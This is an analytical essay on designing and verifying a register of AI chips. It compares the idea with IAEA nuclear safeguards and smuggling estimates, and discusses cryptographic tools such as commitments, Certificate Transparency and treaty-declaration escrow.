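All these methods need the operator's cooperation, and a government can withdraw it. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. On 13 June, Israel began bombing the sites, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235 at that time. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

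By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into each of its undamaged plants at least once, except a power station under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran kept them out of the bombed plants, where the highly enriched uranium had been. The agency turned to commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly coming and going near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

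Access became even worse after a second war broke out at the end of February. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, between the IAEA's reports in February and June. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

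On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated another report. By then it had lacked continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for more than a year, and it did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium was (both figures are from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", but he did not say that Iran had diverted anything. In June he had mentioned a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

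Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and has still not been inside. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that, despite the declaration, the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material.

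The figure of 440.9 kg is out of date, even if it was accurate for June 2025 and nobody has altered the records since. A list of 23,500 chips would also go out of date if a government closed a data centre to inspectors and cut the centre's connection to the outside world.

Shavit suggests that refusing to cooperate would be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit. Iran's case is less clear-cut. Its government says that normal inspections are impossible while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again, and it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Outsiders may well doubt that this is the whole explanation, but a country under attack has reasons to keep inspectors out even if it has hidden nothing. An agreement on chips would need to specify in advance what happens when inspections stop.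 For example, it could let exporters suspend deliveries without proving that any chips were missing.

If inspectors return to Iran and find all 440.9 kg, they will at least know that none of it has gone into a bomb. Finding all 23,500 chips after a similar absence would be less reassuring, because somebody could have used them elsewhere for a year and brought them back.

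## Finding chips that were never declared

Suppose the company with 23,500 declared chips keeps another 2,000 in a warehouse across town and has never entered them in the register. Its books still show zero chips unaccounted for, because the 2,000 are missing from the opening stock, the receipts and the closing count. An inspector who picks chips at random from the register will never pick one of them.

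A public log also cannot reveal undeclared chips, because its proofs cover only the chips that somebody has entered. Evidence that a list is complete has to come from outside the list, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

### Iraq and North Korea

According to Baker, the IAEA's standard agreements were for checking known plants, not finding secret ones. Iraq had such an agreement but still came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s with the help of secret facilities. Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them powers well beyond their usual ones.

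Iraq also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but it gave up after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under a standard agreement, but Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that routine inspections missed. Good accounting probably deters theft from declared plants, but it gives a determined state a reason to build undeclared ones.

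In 1992 the IAEA compared North Korea's first declaration with samples from its plants and found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Laboratories can detect this kind of understatement because one isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which lets them estimate when the plutonium was separated from used fuel. The samples could not show where the extra plutonium was, and the diplomacy that followed failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

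### What the Additional Protocol added

Under a standard agreement, the IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. In practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first, and it rarely asks. It did not ask for one even after Israel bombed a building in Syria that news reports described as a possible reactor.

Iraq's near success persuaded governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states began adopting in the late 1990s. It requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, closed plants, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice.

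The protocol also lets inspectors go almost anywhere else in the country to take environmental samples. They might wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for uranium particles. If the samples do not settle the question, the inspectors can look around and measure radiation. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring site or by other means.

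The IAEA used these powers in Iran, where it found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Baker knows of no other state that pursued nuclear weapons with the protocol in force, so the protocol's record is good but short. States can refuse to adopt it, and even when they do adopt it, the IAEA may take years to conclude that nothing is hidden. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements.

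### Who found the hidden sites

Inspectors who are allowed to go anywhere still need to know where to look. Baker identifies four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and its normal procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council.

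Four states are a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from before the Additional Protocol applied to them. The Iranian case is also disputed, because many people credit a dissident group with revealing the first two sites. Baker is more convinced by the argument that American intelligence told the IAEA first. Even so, the experts he cites agree that intelligence is essential.

Intelligence agencies still need the inspectors, because other governments may suspect that a tip is wrong or politically motivated. An inspection can turn a secret claim into evidence that those governments will accept. A chip inspectorate would need to check tips in the same way, especially if the tip came from American intelligence and concerned a warehouse in China. Baker suggests giving it the right to make "challenge inspections" at suspected sites anywhere in a country.

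Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would lack one of the IAEA's best tools, which is detecting the distinctive particles that uranium enrichment scatters. Baker finds no obvious counterpart for AI. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat, which satellites can detect, but a chip in a crate does neither. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend concentrating on the chips and their narrow supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

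### Counting chips as they leave the factory

A chip factory etches many copies of a circuit onto a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then tests the copies and cuts them apart into dies. Another plant seals the working dies into packages and tests the result. A register can compare the number of chips that should come out of this process with the number that the manufacturer enters:

expected chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per package × share of packages that work

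The share of dies that work is called the *yield*. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and every package needs two dies. The table compares the factory's true output with what it could report by understating its die yield by two percentage points.

| Stage | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working dies (70% or 68%) | 420,000 | 408,000 |
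| Packages assembled | 210,000 | 204,000 |
| Working chips (95%) | 199,500 | 193,800 |

Reporting the false yield hides 5,700 chips. If they were B200s, their combined performance would be about 17 times the threshold in the American export rule of November 2026. Yields also change as engineers improve a process, so an inspector could not call 68% implausible just because last year's yield was 70%.

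A chip factory could misstate its yield, much as a nuclear operator can adjust its waste figures to tune its material unaccounted for. But dies can be counted, and the factory's testing machines record which ones fail. An inspector who had those records, and could count the rejected dies before the factory destroyed them, would not need to trust the reported yield. She would still have to test some of the rejects, because a die that fails as a top model may work well enough to sell as a cheaper one. She would also need to count unfinished wafers at the start and end of the period, since a chip takes months to make.

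Baker suggests further checks outside the testing room, such as putting instruments on the chip-making machines, watching for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitoring what leaves the factory. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at missile assembly plants, where 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. A chip fits in a pocket, so the same method would be far more intrusive at a chip factory. Numbering chips consecutively would be cheaper, and a withheld chip would leave a gap in the sequence unless the factory had never numbered it.

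A company could also build a chip factory in secret. To detect this, Baker proposes using satellite images, the sales records of firms that supply chip factories, and challenge inspections. A secret factory should be easier to find than hidden chips, because an advanced factory is enormous and depends on machines from very few suppliers.

Outsiders currently have to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, bases its estimate on Nvidia's revenue and likely chip prices. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025. A 1% error in that total would be 70,000 chips, so a register would need the factory's own counts.

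### How many chips have already slipped through

Smuggled chips are the best-studied example of hardware missing from official records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order. This produces a spread of possible totals for smuggled chips.

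The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 higher, at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same measure. Epoch AI's median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

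Epoch AI also compares the main estimates by number of chips, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model.

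Epoch AI also used a second method. It collected indictments and press investigations, which alleged the diversion of chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI estimated at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling.

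One large case in the collection works much like a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, a gap of about 50,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these went to China, because the gap does not show where the chips are.

Trade statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes, such as servers that travelled through Hong Kong and were classified differently by the two customs services.

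The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a still larger estimate of the restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China, more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculated that this would power 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s. The number of chips is smaller if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of each server.

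Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that recent court cases involve less than half of one percent of its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 3%, because court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

Open records reveal even less. In documents from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified just 56 chips that Chinese institutions had bought, worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026) says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

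### Bringing old chips into the register

A new register would have to cover millions of chips already in use. Chips are easiest to hide during the opening inventory, because there is no earlier count to compare it with. Scher and Thiergart suggest establishing the initial stock from owners' reports and physical inspections, or by monitoring factories.

Manufacturers' sales records would help a great deal. Suppose they list 7 million identifiers and owners declare 6.6 million of them. The remaining 400,000 chips may be broken, forgotten or smuggled, but investigators would know their identifiers and who first bought them. Without the sales records, nobody would know that those chips were missing from the register. This works only for manufacturers that kept sales records and are willing to share them.

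An amnesty could persuade some owners to declare their chips. A company in Malaysia that had bought chips through a dubious reseller might do so in return for immunity from prosecution. The offer would mean much less to a company in China, where selling the restricted chips is not a crime. The amnesty would have to cover only chips made before a fixed date, or smugglers could count on another one.

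A government could offer to buy the chips instead, but this would be expensive. CNAS cites a smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, buying back the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate through 2025 would cost about $23 billion, more than a hundred times the $191 million annual budget that CNAS gives for the Bureau of Industry and Security. The actual price would depend on the mix of chip models. Sellers could also use the money to replace their chips with newer ones.

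The remaining option is to wait. A B200 has about seven times the performance score of an A100, a model from 2020, so old chips gradually become a smaller part of the world's computing power. But they may still be useful. Tom's Hardware reports that five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that older unregistered hardware weakens a registry for as long as that hardware remains useful.

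### Could the public spot an unlisted chip?

If the register were a public log, more people could look for omissions. A buyer of second-hand chips could check whether the chips were listed. A cloud company that obeyed the rules would have a commercial reason to report a competitor that did not. Journalists could look up serial numbers from photographs that sellers post online.

Outsiders already find restricted chips. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300s inside the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, using an Nvidia monitoring program that data centres can accidentally leave open to the internet. Lava could not tell where the chips were or how they got there. If it had been able to read the chips' identifiers, a public log might have shown who last declared them, giving investigators a place to start.

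But people who hide chips have no reason to look them up in the log, since an unlogged chip still runs. A Chinese buyer may know that the chips are smuggled and prefer them to have no entry. Smugglers can also remove the evidence an outsider would need. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes a ring in Texas that allegedly took Nvidia's labels off $160 million worth of shipments.

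This objection is strong against relying on buyers in China, but weaker for chips still in countries that enforce the rules. There, manufacturers could refuse repairs and software support for unlisted chips, and lenders could refuse to accept them as collateral. Honest buyers would then have a reason to check the register, and dishonest sellers would have fewer customers. But a missing entry would be suspicious only if the register already covered older chips. Otherwise, a seller could plausibly say the chip was made before the register began.

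Insiders may be more useful than the general public, because they know about chips that outsiders never see. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, as America's financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. It also estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. At those rates, a warehouse worker who reported such a case could receive at least $20 million. If there were a public log, the worker could check a few chips' identifiers against it before taking the risk of coming forward.

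## Who may read the records and who checks the record-keeper

If chips were recorded in a public log, a warehouse worker could check chips against it, but thieves, competitors and foreign armies could read it too. The IAEA avoids this problem by keeping its records confidential, so outsiders have to rely on its conclusions. A chip register's designers have to decide who may read the entries and whom everyone else must trust, which are separate questions. For example, the entries could be secret and the public could still check that nobody had deleted any.

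### What the IAEA keeps secret

States report to the IAEA on the understanding that it will keep the information confidential. INFCIRC/153, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), bars the agency from publishing the information or giving it to any state, organisation or person. The agency may, however, give specific details to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their work, but only as far as its duties require. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The IAEA's agreement with Iran repeats INFCIRC/153's duty to protect commercial secrets almost word for word.

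The agency must also limit its requests to the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises without taking a copy. An American nuclear company that wants special handling for a document must identify the document and give reasons. The NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the agency.

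Secrecy is also meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. Draft guidance from the IAEA (2025) traces the need for confidentiality to two treaties, one on protecting nuclear material and one on nuclear terrorism.

### What a public chip log would expose

Suppose a public log shows that the company with 23,500 chips received another 5,000 at a named address on 3 February. The delivery would be worth $250 million to a thief at $50,000 per chip, the price in the smuggler's order that CNAS cited. A competitor could work out how large a model the company might train next. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud companies often say little about the location and capacity of their large data centres, and that knowing how much computing power went into a model helps rivals estimate the cost of matching it.

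Armed forces have more to lose from open records, because a complete public log would give an enemy the addresses of a country's largest military data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. It describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness a state needs to show that it is keeping an agreement may make it less secure.

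INFCIRC/153 offers one way to handle military chips. A state that withdraws uranium from safeguards for a submarine reactor must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the uranium, but need not reveal anything classified about the submarine. A chip register could similarly record how many chips a state had moved to military use without saying where they were. The exemption would be riskier for chips, because a military data centre can train the same models as a civilian one.

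A public log would also expose small buyers, such as a university laboratory with 16 chips. Sastry and colleagues ask how far a registry could exempt them. But in one of the smuggling routes that CNAS modelled, shell companies each buy fairly few chips, so a blanket exemption would help smugglers. It would be better to record small purchases without publishing them.

### The private names in certificate logs

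Certificate Transparency has already exposed information that companies wanted to keep private. A certificate lists the names of the sites it covers, including those of internal servers, such as "payroll-test.example.com". Anyone can collect these names from the logs and often guess from them what a server does or which software it runs.

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) tested whether anyone was watching the certificate logs. The researchers created 11 web addresses containing random 12-character strings, which nobody could have guessed, and revealed them only by obtaining logged certificates for them. Strangers' computers began looking up the addresses between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the certificates appeared. One machine, on a network known for ignoring complaints, also probed 30 ports (numbered entry points for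 network connections) on the researchers' servers, probably for malicious purposes.

The same researchers used the logs to find more than 126,000 probable phishing addresses that imitated Apple, PayPal and three other services, so the public logs helped defenders as well as attackers. Both would also read a chip log. Because readers can act on new entries this quickly, the log should not include a delivery until the chips have arrived.

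Site owners asked to hide parts of their domain names in the logs. In *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) set out the options for Google's Chrome browser. He called unlimited hiding "non-viable", because an authority could log a certificate for a name like "?.com", from which monitors would learn nothing. One compromise was to allow hiding only below a name such as "secret.example.com", so that the owner could still recognise a certificate for its own domain. Ben Laurie, one of the logs' designers, suggested letting each domain's owner decide how much to hide. That makes sense for certificates, because the owner is the likely victim of a bad one, but it would be a poor rule for chips, because the owner may be the smuggler.

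Stradling and Messeri (2017) drafted a standard for hiding names, *CT Domain Label Redaction*. They argued that exposing private names might be unnecessary, since people looking for suspicious certificates mainly need the registered domain, such as "example.com". The draft expired that July. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* records a dispute over whether hiding names helps much, since they also leak in other ways. It also mentions a case much closer to chips: makers of connected devices such as cars and baby monitors would not want device numbers in public logs.

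The objection that secrets leak anyway is fairly strong for the location of a large data centre, which satellites can see, but much weaker for the number and type of chips inside. A log could show only the owner and country of each entry, so that owners could spot entries they had not made and governments could see which entries concerned their territory.

### Why hashing a serial number does not hide it

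A register's operator might try to protect its entries by publishing only a hash of each chip's serial number. Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can guess a serial number, hash it and check whether the result matches. If serial numbers have 13 digits, a fast graphics card that calculates 10 billion hashes a second could try all 10 trillion possibilities in about 17 minutes. If the manufacturer numbers its chips consecutively, there may be only a few million candidates, which would take less than a second.

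Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, reject plain hashes of private site names for the same reason. They use *commitments* instead. A simple way to make one is to add a long random number, called a *salt*, to the record before hashing it:

commitment = hash(record, salt)

A 32-byte salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try with even one guessed record. The owner keeps the salt secret. To prove later what the record contained, the owner reveals the record and the salt, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the log. The commitment is *hiding*, because it reveals nothing useful about the record, and *binding*, because the owner has no practical way to find another record and salt that fit.

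Each record needs its own salt, because with a shared salt, opening one record would expose the others to guessing. An owner could also avoid awkward questions by claiming to have lost a salt, so the register should treat any commitment the owner does not open on request as a missing declaration.

In Eskandarian and colleagues' scheme, the log contains the registered domain and a commitment to the private part of the name. The certificate includes the salt used in the commitment, so a visitor to the site can check the log entry, but someone who reads only the log can't learn the private part. A chip's seller could likewise give the buyer the salt for the chip's latest entry.

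Hidden entries can still reveal a lot. If 5,000 new commitments signed by one company appear on the same day, readers can guess that it has bought 5,000 chips. The company could avoid this by making one commitment to the whole delivery or by adding dummy entries.

### What monitors can no longer check

Inclusion and consistency proofs use only hashes, so they work just as well on entries that nobody can read. Checks that depend on the contents do not:

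| What a public monitor wants to know | Open entries | Hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| Has anybody removed or changed an entry? | Yes | Yes |
| How many entries has a company signed? | Yes | Yes, if signatures are visible |
| Do two sites claim the same chip? | Yes | No |
| Did the buyer record the chips that the seller shipped? | Yes | No |
| Has anyone declared a particular chip? | Yes | No |

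Two commitments to the same serial number look unrelated because each has a different salt. In the certificate scheme, a monitor who knows how many private names a company has registered can compare that number with the number of entries in the log. If the company registered 40 and the log contains 41, either a certificate is fraudulent or the log's count is wrong for some other reason. In a chip log, a correct count would not show whether two entries listed the same chip.

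Someone must therefore be able to read the hidden entries, and access can be tiered. An owner could see its own entries, a government could see those for chips on its territory, and an international inspectorate could see them all. The public would see only hashes and totals. Owners would give officials the records and salts to check against the public hashes, which would prevent an owner from showing one version of a record to its own government and another to the inspectorate. The inspectorate could look for chips claimed twice, but the public would have to trust its findings.

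### Proving a total without revealing the parts

Another kind of commitment, the *Pedersen commitment*, lets a company prove how many chips it has in total without revealing how many are at each site. Eskandarian and colleagues use Pedersen commitments to prove things about certificates, and the same mathematics works for adding up chips.

Suppose a company has 3,000 chips at one site and 4,000 at another. To keep the example small enough to check by hand, we count in thousands. For each site, the company raises 2 to the power of the count, multiplies the result by 3 raised to the power of a secret random number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23.

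1. For the first site, the company picks the secret number 5. It calculates 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12.
2. For the second site, it picks 4. It calculates 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296, which leaves 8.
3. It publishes 12 and 8, and says that its total is 7 and that its secret numbers add up to 9.
4. A reader multiplies the commitments: 12 × 8 = 96, which leaves 4.
5. The reader then calculates 2⁷ × 3⁹ = 2,519,424, which also leaves 4, so the total fits.

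The method works because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The reader learns that the total is 7,000 but not how the company divides it between the sites.

This small version is easy to cheat because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Anyone who knows such a link between the two base numbers can make a commitment fit a different count. Real systems use enormous numbers, chosen so that nobody knows the link.

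The company could also cheat by inventing a third site with minus 2,000 chips, which would bring its total down to 5,000. To rule this out, the company has to add a *range proof* for each site, which shows that the hidden count is zero or more. A range proof is a type of *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Even a correct total can reveal too much. If a government publishes the combined total for two companies, each can subtract its own chips to learn how many the other has. If a company publishes monthly totals and opens one site between two reports, the change reveals roughly how big the site is. The proof shows that the hidden numbers add up to the total, but not that they match the chips at each site.

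### Whom an outsider has to trust

The IAEA gives outsiders a checked conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Under its rules, the technical result of its work should be a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. Other states and the public cannot routinely read these statements because they are confidential. The IAEA (2013) includes among its principles that its conclusions are independent, objective and based on its own findings, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

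States also have some say in who inspects them. The IAEA needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it, and if the state later objects to that inspector, which it can do at any time, the agency has to propose someone else. This gives the state some protection against spies, but the state could also use it to remove an inspector who knew its plants too well. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to the Board.

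The Board is a political body. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024), it has 35 members, approves safeguards agreements and supervises the agency's inspection work in general. The Board may find that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. Outsiders may also be unable to follow the Board's debates. The IAEA's *Record of the 1230th Meeting* (2009), which covers a Board debate on safeguards, is marked "For official use only".

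The IAEA's willingness to report its own failures is some reassurance that it is independent. In 2025 it said that it could no longer draw a conclusion about some states with little nuclear material, because they still had an outdated version of their agreement. The Board's praise in November 2025 for the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" in Iran is only weak evidence of independence, because the Board supervises the agency.

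Readers of a public log can check that its history has not been altered, as long as they compare tree heads to confirm that they are all seeing the same log. They still have to trust whoever made the entries, because they cannot see inside the data centres. An inspectorate can go inside, check the entries against the chips, and tell outsiders whether they match.

### Does secrecy persuade more owners to take part?

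The argument for confidentiality, which Krawec makes for her hardware report, is that owners will declare more if they know that rivals will not see what they declare. The IAEA's experience is consistent with this, since 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of them to have one, so the figure does not show how many would have refused if their reports had been public.

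Confidentiality may also make declarations more honest. A company that expects thieves and competitors to read its entries has a reason to understate its stock even if it has broken no rules.

The main objection to a secret register is that it puts everybody's secrets in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's data on AI computing would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that even staff moving between the regulator and competing companies could take valuable knowledge with them. Salted commitments reduce this risk only if owners keep the salts and records until an official needs them, because a thief could steal them all in one break-in if the inspectorate stored them.

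Secrecy also makes it hard to notice when a registrar has come to serve the companies it regulates. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards that do not require publishing the data, including internal inspectors general, whistleblower protection, court review and public reports on the regulator's work. These safeguards are useful, but outsiders then have to trust the inspectors general and courts as well.

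### Would publicity keep a registrar honest?

Suppose a national registrar wants to protect a favoured company that declared 2,000 chips and later sold them illegally. If the entries are open, competitors and foreign governments can find out that the registrar deleted them. They can also see whether it punishes one company for a late declaration and ignores the same offence by another. An honest registrar can use the open entries to show that accusations of favouritism are false.

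Publicity can also calm unjustified fears. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more. A reliable public total of each country's chips might prevent a similar mistake. They add that more openness could sometimes make a race worse, for example if a country discovered it was further behind than it had thought.

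Publishing a log works only if somebody reads it and can act on what they find. The unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for a long time even though they were in public logs. A registrar could also favour a company by never asking about its undeclared chips, which would leave no entry for the public to read.

A company that catches the registrar omitting one of its entries may not want to reveal the entry's contents. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a zero-knowledge proof for the equivalent problem with certificates, which requires the log to keep its entries in chronological order. The person complaining has the log's signed, timestamped promise to include a certificate. They prove that the timestamp falls between those of two neighbouring entries, which shows that the certificate is missing from the log. The proof reveals neither the certificate nor the neighbouring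 entries. In a 2017 test on a laptop, the proof took about five seconds to produce and two to check, and was about 333 kilobytes long.

A dealer could use a similar proof to show that a registrar had broken its promise without revealing the customer or the number of chips. But investigators would not learn which entry was missing, so it would be harder to find out why the registrar dropped it. Eskandarian and colleagues therefore offer a version that also reveals a hash of the missing item, so that anyone who comes across the item later can recognise it.

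## Designs that combine logged declarations with inspection

Arms-control researchers had to reconcile secrecy with verification long before anyone proposed a register of AI chips. Some of their designs let a state commit to a secret declaration and reveal it to inspectors gradually. Others put ordinary safeguards records on a shared ledger.

### A sealed declaration for North Korea

In talks about giving up nuclear weapons, the United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its warheads, materials and sites. If the talks collapsed, that list would serve as a target list. To reduce this risk, Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggested in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019) that North Korea write out its complete declaration at the start but publish only a hash that commits it to the contents. It would then reveal the declaration one site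 at a time as the talks progressed. Two of the three had explored a similar escrow for warhead stocks in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

The declaration is a Merkle tree based on a map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over North Korea. Each point has an entry at the bottom of the tree, which is a commitment either to the details of a nuclear site or to the statement that there is none. They expect only 100 to 200 entries to describe real sites, but an outsider cannot tell which. North Korea can open any entry with 18 hashes without revealing anything about the rest.

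Each entry has two layers. The outer layer contains the site's type, coordinates and status, along with two random numbers, one chosen by North Korea and one supplied by the inspectors. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and North Korea can keep it sealed until shortly before an inspection.

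The escrow also helps detect missing records, because every place on the map has an entry. If the United States suspects that a valley contains a nuclear site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry describes a nuclear site, the two sides plan an inspection. If the entry lists nothing there, North Korea has to let inspectors look. The threat of inspection works only as long as North Korea honours that obligation.

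The order in which sites are opened also matters. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. Ten accurate entries about well-known sites would provide little evidence about the secret ones. The paper proposes a design and illustrates it with an invented storage site, so nobody knows how real inspectors or negotiators would judge it.

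The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes a version that does not require a treaty partner. A state announces a limit on its missiles in silos and makes a cryptographically protected declaration. Public random number generators help select silos, and the state lets satellites observe that those silos are empty.

### Passports for individual warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that tracks individual warheads instead of sites. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that gains an entry whenever somebody moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. With each entry, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty, for example that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden location. The other side can also challenge the owner to open past entries.

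Perry and Zhukov have published their code and say the system allows several updates a day. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

Perry and Zhukov want to avoid intrusive inspections, so their system depends on each state's internal database being accurate. They argue that a state with a false second database might lose track of a weapon, and that foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. Both arguments are weaker for chips, because a company that loses track of 20 chips loses some money, and satellites will not detect the chips leaving. A smuggler could keep accurate private records and report false ones to the register, so a chip register would still need inspectors.

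### Finland's shared ledger

SLAFKA is a prototype that applies similar technology to routine nuclear accounts. The Finnish nuclear regulator STUK, the Stimson Center (a Washington think tank) and the University of New South Wales launched it in March 2020. It uses a *distributed ledger*, a database that several parties hold copies of. Hashes link the entries so that the parties can detect edits.

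The Stimson Center's report gives some mundane reasons for trying this. STUK's staff had to run a script by hand to match domestic shipments with receipts, and plant operators sent reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email. A more unusual reason is that Finland plans to bury used fuel more than 400 metres underground, where inspectors will not be able to check it again. The repository is due to operate for about a century, and people will have to rely on its records for at least that long.

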